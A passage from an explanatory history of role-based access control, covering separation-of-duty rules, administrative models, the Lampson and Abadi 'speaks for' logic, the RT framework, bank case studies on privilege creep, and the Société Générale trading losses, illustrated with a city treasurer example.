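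The last row follows an example from Li and colleagues. An employee, Bob, places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to pay. He then pays for his own order, though he never has both permissions at once. This matters for any office because promoting a clerk to treasurer is an ordinary way to fill the post. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling a person's unfinished transactions when the permission behind them ends, or keeping a history of who did what. They conclude that the standard's dynamic rule serves least privilege and is unsuitable for enforcing separation of duty.

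Another gap in the static rule is that it limits who holds which roles, but not what each role permits. If an administrator adds "start a payment" to the treasurer's role, Adams can complete a payment alone while the static rule still holds. Sandhu proposed a matching rule for permissions, under which no two mutually exclusive roles may share a permission. That would stop this change, but not the creation of a new "holiday cover" role with both permissions. Li and colleagues report a stronger condition from Richard Kuhn, who proved in 1997 that separation is safe if the permissions of two exclusive roles belong to no other role in the system. All of these rules also depend on each person having only one user name, because the system treats each user name as a separate person.

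Separation of duty can also conflict with the hierarchy. If the treasurer's role is senior to the clerk's, every treasurer counts as a clerk, and the static rule can never hold for the two roles. The 2001 draft therefore doesn't allow a static constraint between two roles when one inherits from the other. The city can put Adams in charge of Baker, but her role should not inherit Baker's permissions.

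A program can quickly check that nobody holds two exclusive roles, because it only has to count each user's roles. Li and colleagues asked the harder question of whether such rules achieve their purpose, which they stated as a policy that at least *k* people must cooperate to complete a task. Equivalently, no *k* − 1 people may have all the necessary permissions between them. If a purchase should take three people, for example, no two employees may have all the permissions needed to complete it.

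Testing this directly is coNP-complete. If some group of *k* − 1 people does have all the permissions, naming them is enough to prove it quickly. But every known method that can always find such a group, or rule one out, relies on a search that can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A city with 1,000 employees has 499,500 pairs to examine when *k* is 3, and about 8 trillion groups of five when *k* is 6. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of exclusive-role rules enforces such a policy is also coNP-complete, even in a basic special case.

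This result is milder than that of Harrison and colleagues, because an algorithm exists, though it may be too slow. Li and colleagues also showed how to translate the question about exclusive-role rules into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that programs solve well in practice. They also gave an efficient method for generating rules that enforce a policy without restricting people more than necessary. An organisation can therefore derive its rules from the policy instead of guessing which rules will enforce it.

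The difficulty has carried over to newer systems. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that the safety problem for next-generation access control, a later model that replaces roles with more general attributes, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but realistic cases with mutually exclusive attributes came close to the algorithm's worst case.

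### Who may appoint

A role system must specify who may assign Diaz the role of treasurer. RBAC96 at first assumes a single security officer who controls everything, which is impractical for an organisation with thousands of roles. ARBAC97, which Sandhu describes alongside it, uses roles to manage roles. Administrative roles may have only permissions to change the system, and ordinary roles may have only permissions to use it.

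A rule for appointments has the form can-assign(*x*, *y*, *Z*). It means that members of administrative role *x* may appoint a user who meets condition *y* to any role in the set *Z*. The condition lists roles that the user must already hold or must not hold. A rule for removals, can-revoke(*x*, *Y*), means that members of *x* may remove users from any role in *Y*. For the treasurer's office, the city could write:

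> can-assign(personnel officer, finance staff and not clerk, {treasurer})
>
> can-assign(personnel officer, finance staff and not treasurer, {clerk})
>
> can-revoke(chief security officer, {treasurer, clerk})

If Diaz is on the finance staff and isn't a clerk, the personnel officer can appoint her treasurer. The system refuses the same appointment for Baker, who is a clerk. The rule about appointing clerks is also necessary, because without it the personnel officer could make Diaz treasurer and then a clerk, which would give her the forbidden combination.

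The personnel officer can't approve payments but can decide who does, and so could appoint as treasurer anyone on the finance staff who is willing to share the proceeds of fraudulent payments. A personnel officer who belongs to the finance staff could take the post personally, unless the city also makes administrative and ordinary roles mutually exclusive. Sandhu mentions this option, under which security administrators manage permissions that they can't use, but it wouldn't stop the officer from appointing an accomplice. Limiting the treasurer's role to one member helps more, because the personnel officer then can't appoint anyone while Diaz holds the post, and under the rules above only the chief security officer can remove her.

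Other administrators may control the permissions. ARBAC97 has corresponding rules for attaching permissions to roles, and Sandhu suggests that the people who run an application should decide what a teller can do, while the personnel department decides who is a teller. The city has to watch both decisions, because an administrator who can move "approve" into the clerk's role can give Baker the treasurer's main power without changing anyone's title.

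Removing a person from a role normally removes them from that role only. If the treasurer's role inherits the permissions of the finance staff, and an administrator removes Adams from the finance staff but forgets that she is also treasurer, she keeps the permissions of both roles. Sandhu calls this kind of removal weak revocation. Strong revocation also removes the person from every senior role, but each of those removals needs its own authorisation. An administrator who has power over the finance staff role but not the treasurer's role can't complete it.

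A removal also takes effect regardless of who made the appointment. Sandhu thought this fit the purpose of roles, since organisations grant and revoke membership for their own reasons and not at an administrator's whim. But the rules don't require anyone to check the reason. If the city council chooses the treasurer, its vote has no effect on the computer until an administrator enters it, and the computer also accepts an entry that the council never voted for. ARBAC97 has no step like the one Saltzer and Schroeder imagined, in which a second person must confirm a change. It leaves control of the administrators to a single chief security officer.

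The 2004 standard also leaves open who may administer roles. It defines commands for adding users to roles, but the rules for administering them, on which researchers had not agreed, were deliberately left out.

### The critique and the reply

In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control* (2007), Li, Byun and Bertino welcomed the standard but found errors in its formulas and made five suggestions. For example, the formula for a role's inherited permissions mistakenly includes those of the roles above it instead of the roles below it, so a system that followed it literally would give every junior physician a specialist's permissions.

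Another formula was meant to restrict hierarchies to simple trees by allowing each role only one immediate junior. It requires that if a role inherits from two roles, those two are the same. Since every role inherits from itself, no role could inherit from any other. Li and colleagues say the formula accidentally limits a hierarchy to two levels, which understates the problem.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), three of the standard's original developers, replied in the same issue of the magazine with *RBAC Standard Rationale*. They thanked the critics for pointing out technical errors and noted that anybody could propose an amendment, but they resisted most of the suggestions.

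Li and colleagues wanted to make sessions optional. Some of the most important role products only manage permissions across an organisation's other systems, and have no sessions because users never work in them directly. At least one large bank ran its roles without sessions. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that sessions distinguish roles from ordinary groups, and that without them all of a user's roles are always active, which can violate least privilege. They argued that the management products meet the standard if sessions in the managed systems count, but they were willing to consider recognising systems without sessions in a later version.

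The critics also wanted the standard to accept systems that allow only one active role per session. An auditor can then examine each role separately, instead of the 1,023 combinations that a user with ten roles could otherwise activate. If someone needs the permissions of two roles together, an administrator has to create a combined role, which makes dangerous combinations visible. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that administrators would then create a few very large roles, or that users would log in and out all day or collect several accounts. Both sides appealed to least privilege without offering measurements. The better choice probably depends on whether an organisation's roles match whole jobs or single tasks.

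A smaller suggestion was to separate the relations administrators edit from those the system can compute from them, such as the list of a role's members. The developers said they included the computed relations to make the model easier to read, and that products did not have to store them.

The disagreement about changing a hierarchy affects which permissions a role keeps. Suppose a project manager's role inherits from the engineer's role and the quality-assurance role. Before a release, the company temporarily lets the engineer's role inherit from quality assurance too. When the company later deletes that link, the standard's procedure also deletes the manager's direct link to quality assurance, because the system records only the resulting order of seniority and not which links someone added on purpose.

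Keeping all the other links causes the opposite problem. If architects inherit from engineers, they gain the quality-assurance permissions during the release and keep them afterwards, so the software itself produces privilege creep that nobody decided on. Li and colleagues proposed storing the links that people add and computing the rest. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu doubted that this was the best approach and suggested delegation for temporary arrangements. They also wrote that the standard keeps the implied links, but its text leaves the choice to whoever builds the system. Li and colleagues seem to have the better argument, since the order of seniority alone does not contain the information needed to undo a change.

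Finally, Li and colleagues distinguished three things that seniority can mean: members of the senior role count as members of the junior one, the senior role receives the junior one's permissions, or activating the senior role also activates the junior one. If only the permissions pass upward, an administrator can defeat the static rule by creating a role senior to both clerk and treasurer and giving it to Baker. Baker then has the permissions of both roles without officially holding either.

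The standard's definition of static separation prevents this by counting inherited membership. Its dynamic rule lacks this protection because the function that switches on a role checks only the roles the user names. If Baker switches on "senior clerk" and "finance director", which inherit from clerk and treasurer, the system finds no conflict, and Baker can start and approve payments in one session.

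Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu called this analysis incomplete and warned that giving hierarchies different meanings in different circumstances would confuse practitioners. They also rejected a statement about the third meaning, because the standard lets a user activate a junior role directly, and declared the rest of the discussion moot. But Li and colleagues had made that statement about a system that used only the third meaning. The dynamic loophole arises when the senior role is active and the junior role is not, and letting users activate the junior role separately doesn't close it. A city that relies on the dynamic rule would have to find out whether its software counts inherited roles as active.

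## 1991 to 2002: a role as a principal

The standard role model suits an organisation whose computers all rely on the same table of role members. It works less well when a request crosses a network, because the machine that holds the ledger may have no record of Adams and no reason to trust the machine she is using. From 1991 to 1994, researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed another approach, which treated a position such as treasurer as a principal in its own right and set rules for proving that a message counts as the treasurer's.

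### Speaking for an office

The rules form a logic in which principals make statements, and "A says s" means that principal A makes the statement s. Lampson and colleagues treat requests as statements too, reading a request to approve order 12 as the claim that approving it would be a good thing, which can be true or false.

People's statements reach a computer only through a channel, such as a keyboard wire or an encryption key. Adams has a secret key and a public key. She signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The checker then knows that the message was signed with Adams's key, and has to deduce anything further, including that the statement is hers.

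The deductions depend on a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, we can believe that B says it too. A key speaks for its owner, a member speaks for a group, and whoever holds a job position speaks for that position. Lampson and colleagues admit that letting any member speak for a group is only the simplest meaning for groups, since speaking for the US Congress takes a majority of both houses. The relation is transitive, so if Adams's key speaks for Adams and Adams speaks for the Treasurer, her key speaks for the Treasurer.

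The logic also has two ways to combine principals. The joint principal A ∧ B says only what A and B both say, so an access list that names Treasurer ∧ Auditor requires both to make the request. Formally, A speaks for B exactly when A = A ∧ B, since requiring B's agreement adds nothing if B already agrees with everything A says. The second combination is quoting, written B|A, which says s when B says that A says s. This doesn't prove that A said s, since B could be mistaken or lying.

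New facts about who speaks for whom come from the handoff axiom: if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. The intuitive justification is that A could simply repeat whatever B wanted to say. The more useful handoff rule follows from it:

> If A′ speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.

### Adams as Treasurer

Suppose a city registrar certifies keys and appointments, and every checker has the registrar's public key and accepts that this key speaks for any principal the city has named. This requires broad trust, but it only makes explicit a power the registrar already has, since a registrar who can certify Adams's key could also certify a false one and sign messages in her name.

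The registrar signs two certificates. One states that Adams's key speaks for Adams, and the other that Adams speaks for the Treasurer. The access list for payment orders lets the Treasurer approve them and doesn't mention Adams.

To act in a role, a person quotes it. "Adams as Treasurer" is defined as Adams|Treasurer, so Adams signs the message "the Treasurer says: approve order 12". The checker reasons as follows:

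1. Adams's key says that the Treasurer says "approve order 12". (The signature is valid.)
2. Adams's key speaks for Adams. (Handoff rule, first certificate.)
3. Adams says that the Treasurer says "approve order 12". (From 1 and 2.)
4. Adams as Treasurer says "approve order 12". (Definition of "as".)
5. Adams speaks for the Treasurer. (Handoff rule, second certificate.)
6. Adams as Treasurer speaks for the Treasurer. (From 5.)
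7. The Treasurer says "approve order 12". (From 4 and 6.)

The Treasurer is on the access list, so the checker grants the request. Step 6 needs a rule that *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) adopted for a working system: if A speaks for a group G, then A as G speaks for G. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) had kept groups and roles formally separate, because merging them would "interact somewhat strangely" with its definition of roles. Under that version, the access list would name the treasurer group in the treasurer role, and Adams would have to match both parts.

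Baker can also sign "the Treasurer says: approve order 13". Unlike in the standard role model, anyone here may adopt any role. Baker's message gets as far as step 4, where "Baker as Treasurer" makes the request. No certificate connects Baker to the Treasurer, and no access list includes "Baker as Treasurer", so the checker refuses the request.

### Replacing Adams with Diaz

Signed certificates, like capabilities, are hard to revoke. The registrar also has a reason to make them last, because a signing key is safest on a machine that is off the network, and a registrar who keeps it there can't reissue every certificate each hour. If Adams's certificate lasts a year and she leaves in March, she could keep approving payments until it expires.

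Lampson and colleagues solve this by requiring two signatures with different lifetimes. They describe the scheme for certifying a person's key, but it works equally well for an appointment. The registrar signs a weaker certificate, valid for a year, which states that Adams and a countersigning server jointly speak for the Treasurer. The server is always on the network. It signs a short-lived statement that Adams may speak for the server's half as well as her own. The joint authority rule combines the two:

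> If A′ ∧ B speaks for A, and B speaks for A′, then B speaks for A.

Here A is the Treasurer, B is Adams, and A′ is the server quoting Adams. Adams therefore speaks for the Treasurer until the earlier of the two expiry dates. The quotation ties each countersignature to one person, so nobody else can use the one for Adams.

Suppose countersignatures last 30 minutes, the lifetime the group typically used for handoffs. Adams leaves at five o'clock on Friday, and the server stops countersigning for her. By half past five she can't approve anything, although the registrar's certificate hasn't expired. The registrar signs a certificate for Diaz, the server starts countersigning it on Monday, and the same seven steps work with her name in place of Adams's. As with a treasurer group, nobody has to edit the access lists.

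A thief who takes over the server could keep countersigning for Adams until her year runs out, but couldn't make Baker treasurer, because the registrar never signed a certificate for Baker. At worst, the thief could delay someone's removal. If the server breaks down, Diaz loses her authority within half an hour too. This scheme is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's unbuilt idea of having a second party confirm each appointment.

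### When everything Adams says is official

The certificate "Adams speaks for the Treasurer" covers every statement she makes. If Adams signs an order to pay her kitchen builder without mentioning her office, the checker still deduces that the Treasurer ordered the payment. The same happens if a faulty game running under her name sends the order.

Adams can also appoint people. If she says that Baker speaks for the Treasurer, then the Treasurer says so too, and the handoff axiom makes it true. Lampson and colleagues adopted this axiom for simplicity but warned in a footnote that it is too powerful when the principal handing off authority is a group. Abadi and colleagues declined to make it a general axiom because it would let any member of a group add others. A system can instead accept only selected handoffs, such as appointments that the registrar makes. The damage from an improper appointment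 is also limited in time, because Baker's proof relies on Adams's certificate and lapses with it.

The operator "as" lets Adams use only part of her authority. Suppose she starts the game as "Adams as Staff". When the game sends its payment order, the checker can deduce only that "the Treasurer as Staff" made the request, and that weaker principal isn't on the list for payment orders. The game can't recover the rest of her authority by itself. Abadi and colleagues suggested that it may be best to give users only restricted powers when they log in, and make them authenticate again for more.

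Lampson and colleagues assume that a person always speaks for herself in any role, since acting in a role is supposed to be a way of having less power. A registrar therefore can't exclude Adams's private messages by certifying only that *Adams as Treasurer* speaks for the Treasurer. Adams speaks for *Adams as Treasurer*, which speaks for the Treasurer, so a message she signs without naming any role still counts as the Treasurer's. Lampson and colleagues accept this, and say that a principal must be careful that whatever it says on its own is appropriate for any role it may adopt. The operator helps an honest treasurer who remembers to use it, but it can't help the city distinguish her official orders from her private ones.

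### A program acting for someone

The operator "for" names both a program and the person it acts for. "PayProg for Adams" is the payment program acting on Adams's behalf, and it can make requests only if both take part. Adams signs a statement that the program, when it quotes her, speaks for "PayProg for Adams", and the program signs its acceptance. If Adams instead handed off her authority to the program, it would speak for her on everything, and its requests would reach the checker under her name alone.

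The city can put "PayProg for Treasurer" on the access list for the ledger. Adams can then change the ledger only through the payment program, which can't change it without the treasurer. This is one way to enforce Clark and Wilson's rule that records change only through approved transactions. It also lets a server refuse a machine known to be malicious, even if a user has logged in there.

Delegation also has to end when Adams logs out. At login, the workstation creates a temporary key, and Adams's delegation takes effect only while the workstation countersigns it with that key. When she logs out, the workstation discards the secret half of the key. It can then no longer renew the delegation, so it loses the power to act for her within 30 minutes.

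Hardy's compiler had trouble because it didn't have to specify whose authority it was using. In Taos, a program that sends a message must supply the authority for it as an input, so the programmer may choose the wrong authority but can't forget to choose one. Designers of AI agents have recently returned to combined principals like those in Taos.

### One name, many offices

Abadi and colleagues gave their formulas a precise meaning in terms of possible worlds. Each principal has a set of worlds it can't rule out, and it says whatever is true in all of them. A role works as a filter that removes some of those worlds, so Adams as Treasurer says everything Adams says and perhaps more. (Saying more makes a principal weaker here. A group says whatever any member says, so it deserves no more trust than its least reliable member.)

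Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, criticized this design because the filter belongs to the name of the role, so everybody who uses the name shares one filter. If Adams and Baker both use a role called User, the same filter limits each of them in that role, though they may have wanted quite different limits.

Howell and Kotz worked out the consequences in a later model of names that has the same fault. Bob names Charlie as his doctor, and lets his doctor decide certain things for him. Alice, who believes everything true and nothing false, is her own doctor. Because "doctor" has one meaning for everyone, Alice's arrangement restricts what it can mean for Bob. In the worst case, "Bob's doctor" means the same as Bob, so Charlie speaks for Bob about his money as well as his health.

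This is a fault in what the formulas mean, and Howell and Kotz don't report any system that granted a wrong request because of it. Their other, more practical complaint is that to create a new restricted role, Adams has to get "Adams as NewRole" onto the access list of every object the role should reach, and she may have no right to edit some of those lists.

Their remedy is a limited form of "speaks for", which Lampson and colleagues had mentioned in passing. B speaks for A *regarding T* if A agrees with B's statements that belong to the set T, but not necessarily with B's other statements. The registrar could certify that Adams speaks for the Treasurer regarding payment orders below a certain amount that are dated before her term ends. The certificate would not attribute her other statements to the Treasurer, and no access list would need to change. This improves on the unlimited certificate,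 but T would still include a small enough order to pay Adams's own builder.

Howell and Kotz also made names local, so "Alice's doctor" and "Bob's doctor" are separate principals. Office titles must be local too, because a city and its school district may each have a treasurer.

### Roles defined by a named authority

*Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002) builds a role system, called RT, on local names. RT is meant for organisations that cooperate without a common administrator. In one example, a bookshop wants to give a 15% discount to students of a nearby university. In some earlier systems, the university would have to pass on the discount to each student separately, and do the same for every other shop with an offer. In RT, the shop signs one credential that gives the discount to anyone the university certifies as a student, and students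 prove their status with their student IDs.

RT writes a role as an authority followed by a name. City.treasurer and Schools.treasurer are different roles, and only the city can define who belongs to the first. It does this by signing credentials, which can take several forms:

| Credential | Who belongs to the role |
|---|---|
| City.treasurer ← Diaz | Diaz |
| City.treasurer ← Council.treasurer | Anyone the council names as treasurer |
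| City.buyer ← City.department.buyer | Anyone named as buyer by a body that the city lists as a department |
| City.approver ← City.treasurer ∩ Insurer.insured | Anyone who is the city's treasurer and whom the insurer also lists as insured |

Roles can also have parameters. A company can define managerOf(employee) once instead of creating a separate manager role for each member of staff.

The council appoints Diaz by signing the second credential in the table, "Council.treasurer ← Diaz". In ARBAC97, an administrator would have to enter the council's choice. Here the city's administrators take no part, and they can't enter a treasurer whom the council never chose unless they can sign for the city.

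Removing someone is harder to express, because credentials in RT can add members to a role but never exclude them. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a rule that depends on a credential being absent requires complete information, which a checker in a distributed system rarely has. The council can't sign a credential saying that Adams is no longer treasurer, so it has to withdraw the old one or let it lapse. Lampson and colleagues had met the same limit, since a missing certificate doesn't prove that someone isn't a member of a group.

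This affects separation of duty, because a checker can't apply the 2004 standard's static rule without knowing that Diaz isn't a clerk. Joint principals don't solve this problem. If the access list names Clerk ∧ Treasurer and Baker speaks for both, Baker also speaks for the pair and can make the request alone. Abadi and colleagues wanted a way to require any two *different* members of a group, but left it as an extension.

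RT has manifold roles, which several people fill together. A city can use them to require agreement from any three of five council members, or from a clerk and a treasurer who are different people. Baker could then hold both roles and still be unable to complete a payment alone.

When the city accepts Council.treasurer, it also has to know what the council means by "treasurer". Li and colleagues propose published documents that define a shared vocabulary and explain in ordinary language when an authority should issue each credential. People have to read and follow these explanations, since the checker processes only the credentials.

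### What the proof leaves out

In the 1992 logic, every decision comes with a proof. Lampson and colleagues suggest writing the proof into the audit trail as a complete account of what access the system granted and why. For each payment, Chen could then see the registrar's certificate, the countersignature, the treasurer's signature and each rule that connects them.

If Diaz pays her own builder with the city's money, Chen will find the same valid steps in the same order, because the logic has no premise about what the office is for. The proof establishes that the Treasurer ordered the payment. The checker assumes, based on the access list, that the Treasurer's order is enough to release the money.

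Lampson and colleagues described a role as acting according to a set of rules, and compared it to running a program. A machine can check a program's identity by computing a digest, a short fingerprint of the program's text, and looking for a certificate that links the digest to an approved program. Lampson and colleagues offered no such test for a person, who "can just decide" to follow the rules of a role.

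## Since 1990: roles in large organisations and privilege creep

The models in the last two sections assume that somebody keeps an accurate list of who holds which position. This is hard in a large firm, where thousands of people join, change jobs, fall ill and leave. Dresdner Bank in Germany had run a role system since 1990, two years before Ferraiolo and Kuhn published their rules. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank*, by Schaad, Moffett and Jacob (2001), described the system and gave figures of a kind that companies often withhold for security reasons.

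### Dresdner Bank

The bank had 50,659 employees and 1,459 branches. Before 1990, most of its applications kept their own files of access rights, and administrators entered each employee's rights in each application by hand, which took a lot of work and led to errors. The bank found no suitable commercial product, so it built its own system, the FUB (*Funktionale Berechtigung*, or "functional authorisation").

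A role in the FUB was an official position, such as clerk or group manager, combined with a job function, such as financial analyst. With 65 positions and 368 functions, the bank could have had 23,920 roles, but most of the combinations never occurred. Nobody was both a secretary and a member of the board, for example. The bank used about 1,300 roles for about 40,000 users, or one role for every 31 people. (The other employees, such as cleaners and caterers, did not use the system.)

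Suppose a financial adviser in a branch signs in with a smartcard and a password and opens the application for private customers. The application doesn't determine his rights itself, so it sends his personnel number to the FUB, which looks up his role and returns a list of his rights in that application. These rights also depend on where he works, so he can't open accounts at other branches. The FUB sent about 42,000 of these lists a day to more than 60 applications and took about 85 milliseconds to prepare each one.

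Every night, a program copied each employee's position, function and organisational unit from the personnel database into the FUB. If the city had such a system and its personnel office recorded on Friday that Diaz had replaced Adams, Diaz would have the treasurer's rights by Saturday morning and Adams would have lost them. When an employee left the bank, the link to the role disappeared automatically. Schaad and colleagues thought this elegant, but warned that deleting a person from the personnel database also deleted all of that person's work. Work done in an office should remain when its holder leaves, so that Diaz can find the budget files where Adams left them.

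The bank divided the administration among three groups:

- The personnel department defined the roles and decided who held them.
- The administrators of each application defined its access rights, which they wrote as numbers. In the application for private customers, for instance, 203 was the right to create a new account. One person entered each change and a second person confirmed it.
- The FUB's own administrators decided which roles could use which applications, without knowing what the numbers meant.

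A personnel officer could therefore appoint a friend to an existing role but couldn't give that role new rights. This arrangement is stronger than the single chief security officer of ARBAC97, but it is rarely complete in practice. *An Administration Concept for the Enterprise Role-Based Access Control Model* (Kern, Schaad and Moffett, 2003) states that every company has some administrators who may do everything in the role system. The software it describes, which Kern's employer sold, had a "super administrator" setting for these people.

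### People who did not fit their roles

Ideally, each Dresdner employee had one role. If a colleague fell ill, an administrator could give the stand-in a second role, and a person could have up to four. But the FUB had no sessions, so all of a user's roles were active at once. If Baker covered for Adams, Baker would have the rights of both clerk and treasurer all day, and only vigilant administrators would stop Baker from starting and approving the same payment.

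The bank also had no rules for employees standing in for one another. It couldn't give a stand-in only part of a colleague's rights in an application, and it hadn't decided whether one person could stand in for two colleagues whose duties were supposed to be separate.

Marshall's *A Financial Institution's Legacy Mainframe Access Control System* (2002) describes another way of handling a similar problem, at the Canadian financial company Canada Trust. Branch managers there gave their own staff access through a system the company had used for 22 years. Some employees had different jobs in two branches, and the system gave them a user name for each job, with its own permissions. This keeps the two jobs apart as long as the employee signs in under the right name, but like any second account it weakens separation of duty.

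Canada Trust's designers never found a good way to handle internal auditors either. Auditors belonged to no branch and needed to read every branch's transaction logs, but they were not allowed to use any of the banking applications. Chen's job in the treasurer's office has similar access requirements.

Consultants and temporary staff were a further problem for Dresdner Bank because the personnel database did not include them. There were hundreds at a time, and many left after one project and came back for the next. The FUB's administrators created accounts for them, connected the accounts directly to applications, and usually deactivated the accounts afterwards instead of deleting them. For these users, one group did the work that the bank had divided among three. Dimov (2008), in *Making RBAC Work in Dynamic, Fast-Changing Corporate Environments*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College,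 added that consultants fit badly into roles because two people with that title may need quite different permissions.

Dresdner Bank gave certain employees power of attorney as individuals, but the FUB could attach rights only to a combination of position, function and organisational unit. To give the right to one group manager, an administrator would have to give it to everyone with the same combination. The bank wanted its next system to attach such rights directly to the individual. The treasurer's office could have the same need if the city council authorises Adams by name to sign one loan agreement, because Diaz shouldn't inherit that authority when she takes over. The FUB also couldn't express limits such as "may sign contracts up to DM 100,000".

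A stand-in needs the right permissions and also needs to know which tasks are waiting. Schaad and Moffett's *Separation, Review and Supervision Controls* (2004) studied a branch of about 30 employees at the same bank and distinguished two kinds of obligation. A general obligation, such as processing customers' transfer orders, can apply to every clerk. When an order arrives, it creates a specific obligation to process that order, which must belong to exactly one clerk. Otherwise two clerks might process the order, or nobody could tell who had failed to process it. If a clerk falls ill, somebody has to transfer her specific obligations one by one, because they aren't part of the role.

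It could also be unclear whose orders an employee had to follow. The head of the branch was in charge of discipline for all its staff, but couldn't necessarily tell the senior adviser for private customers how to do his daily work. The adviser answered to a superior in the regional headquarters for that. A system that records only one boss per employee would get one of these relationships wrong.

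### Role explosion and role mining

An organisation can handle many exceptions by creating more roles, but the number of roles grows quickly, which is usually called role explosion. At Canada Trust, a manager could change access only for employees of the same branch, which the software enforced by comparing branch numbers. Marshall found no simple way to do this with the draft role standard of 2001. The city, too, would need a separate manager's role for every branch library if each manager could administer only that library's staff.

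*ARBAC Policy for a Large Multi-National Bank* (Jayaraman, Ganesh and colleagues, 2011) gives an invented example with roles taken from the Dresdner study. Each of the 18 branches has its own 33 roles, 594 in all, although the jobs are the same everywhere. The number of rules for appointing people grows too. If nobody may hold more than three of the five junior roles in a division, an administrator may make someone a clerk only if that person holds at most two of the other four. There is one way to hold none of them, four ways to hold one and six ways to hold two. In the paper's rule format, each combination is a separate rule, so appointing a clerk takes 11 rules.

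Real banks had the same trouble. For *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited retail and investment banks and spent three weeks in the security group of one investment bank. At a large retail bank, a team had taken two years to define 11,000 roles for nearly 22,000 applications. A team at another firm estimated that there would be far more simple roles than employees, in which case roles would add work instead of saving it. Dresdner Bank may have managed with 1,300 partly because the FUB treated the branch as a fact about the employee, which an application could check separately, instead of having a separate set of roles for each branch.

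Kern and colleagues described building roles in two layers as another way to keep them manageable. In one organisation, the managers of each set of resources created small "functional" roles. Each department's role administrators combined these into "business" roles, and other administrators assigned people to the business roles. The people who define each role are then more likely to understand what it permits, though the number of roles doesn't necessarily fall.

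It's hard to find out whether roles save more than they cost. NIST's *RBAC Library*, a list of publications on the subject, mentions a Research Triangle Institute study that attributed 44% of the economic impact of roles to NIST's own research. That figure is of little use to a city deciding whether defining roles would be worth the effort.

Defining roles is a large part of the cost of role-based access control. In one widely used method, analysts divide each job into tasks, work out the ways someone might carry out each task, and list the permissions needed for every step. Dimov argued that this would be impractical in an investment bank, because managers may not know everything their staff do and they regard time spent on the exercise as lost business.

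The alternative, role mining, starts from the permissions that people already have. A program looks for sets of permissions that recur and proposes each set as a role. In one version, it seeks the smallest number of roles that exactly reproduce the existing table. This problem is NP-complete, so a large case may take too long to solve exactly, but a small one is easy to solve by hand. Suppose Adams has moved to the parks department, Diaz is the treasurer, and the table is:

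| | Read ledger | Approve payments | Prepare payments | Edit parks budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | | yes |
| Diaz | yes | yes | | |
| Baker | yes | | yes | |
| Parks clerk | | | | yes |

The smallest solution has three roles. The first contains "read ledger" and "approve payments", the second "read ledger" and "prepare payments", and the third "edit parks budget". The first is clearly the treasurer's role, and its members are Diaz and Adams. The program cannot detect that Adams should have lost those permissions when she moved, so an administrator who accepts the result formally assigns her the treasurer's role by mistake.

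Mined roles can also fail to match any job. Sinclair and colleagues pointed out that this becomes a problem when someone wants to change a role. If a role is only a group of people who happened to have similar permissions, a permission that some of them need may be wrong for the others, and administrators may have to split or merge roles from the start. Dimov added that mined roles quickly go out of date in firms where duties change often. But the investment bank's head of information security scoffed at sorting tens of thousands of people into roles by hand. Sinclair and Smith reported in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that practitioners in other industries also wanted something different from what researchers and vendors could offer.

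### How permissions build up

Adams kept the treasurer's permissions because a transfer requires granting new access and removing old access, and people only notice when the new access is missing. She can't work without access to the parks budget, so she will complain the same day if nobody grants it, but her work goes on as usual if nobody removes her access to the ledger. An administrator also takes a risk by removing a permission, since Adams may turn out to need it, and is unlikely to hear about one left in place.

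Sometimes an employee's old department wants her to keep her access after she moves. Sinclair and colleagues gave the example of an accounts clerk who is promoted but keeps the right to write cheques so he can help at busy times. If his new job lets him edit or delete the records of cheques, he can steal money and hide the theft. People in the industry call this a toxic combination. Static separation of duty should prevent it, but that rule works only if someone has listed the two roles as exclusive and the clerk's old permission still belongs to a role.

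The excess permissions can then pass from one person to another. Sinclair and colleagues found that new or transferred employees often asked for a copy of the permissions of whoever in the department had the most, because a large bank has too many permissions for anyone to pick out the right ones. Dimov described the same practice when one person takes over another's job. If Diaz receives a copy of everything Adams had, she also gets whatever Adams had kept from earlier posts. The treasurer's office then has powers that nobody decided to give it, even if Adams no longer has them.

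Managers may not know that they are responsible for stopping privilege creep. In many financial firms, employees report to different managers for different projects. Sinclair and colleagues found that it was often unclear who should approve or end access, and that IT staff could end up giving people whatever access they asked for.

The evidence for how common privilege creep was is suggestive but weak. Staff told Sinclair and colleagues that they could trace a person's career from the permissions that person had collected. They also gave examples in which 50 to 90% of the people with access to a particular store of data still had access to other information they no longer needed. These reports come from interviews, and the interviewees may well have remembered the worst cases. *IT firms report widespread data risks* describes a 2008 survey in which 78% of 700 American IT practitioners thought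 that employees received access to data they did not need. The survey measured opinions, and Aveksa, a company that sold software for managing access, paid for it.

### The losses at Société Générale

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly made enormous bets on stock markets. Closing them left the bank with a loss of €4.9 billion. Kerviel had joined in 2000 in a unit that supported and checked traders, and later became a trader himself. According to The CFO's magazine article *Trade secrets*, his old log-ins still gave him access to the back-office systems, which let him manipulate the records of his trades. If that were the explanation, it would be a case of privilege creep.

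The bank's internal inspectors gave a different account. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the summary of their report, lists three ways in which Kerviel hid his positions:

- He entered at least 947 fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones, and cancelled them before anybody tried to confirm them.
- He entered at least 115 pairs of fictitious purchases and sales at false prices to hide his profits. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar energy company at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which produced a false loss of €22.7 million.
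- At least nine times, he used provisions, which are corrections to the calculated value of a position, to hide his earnings until the end of the month.

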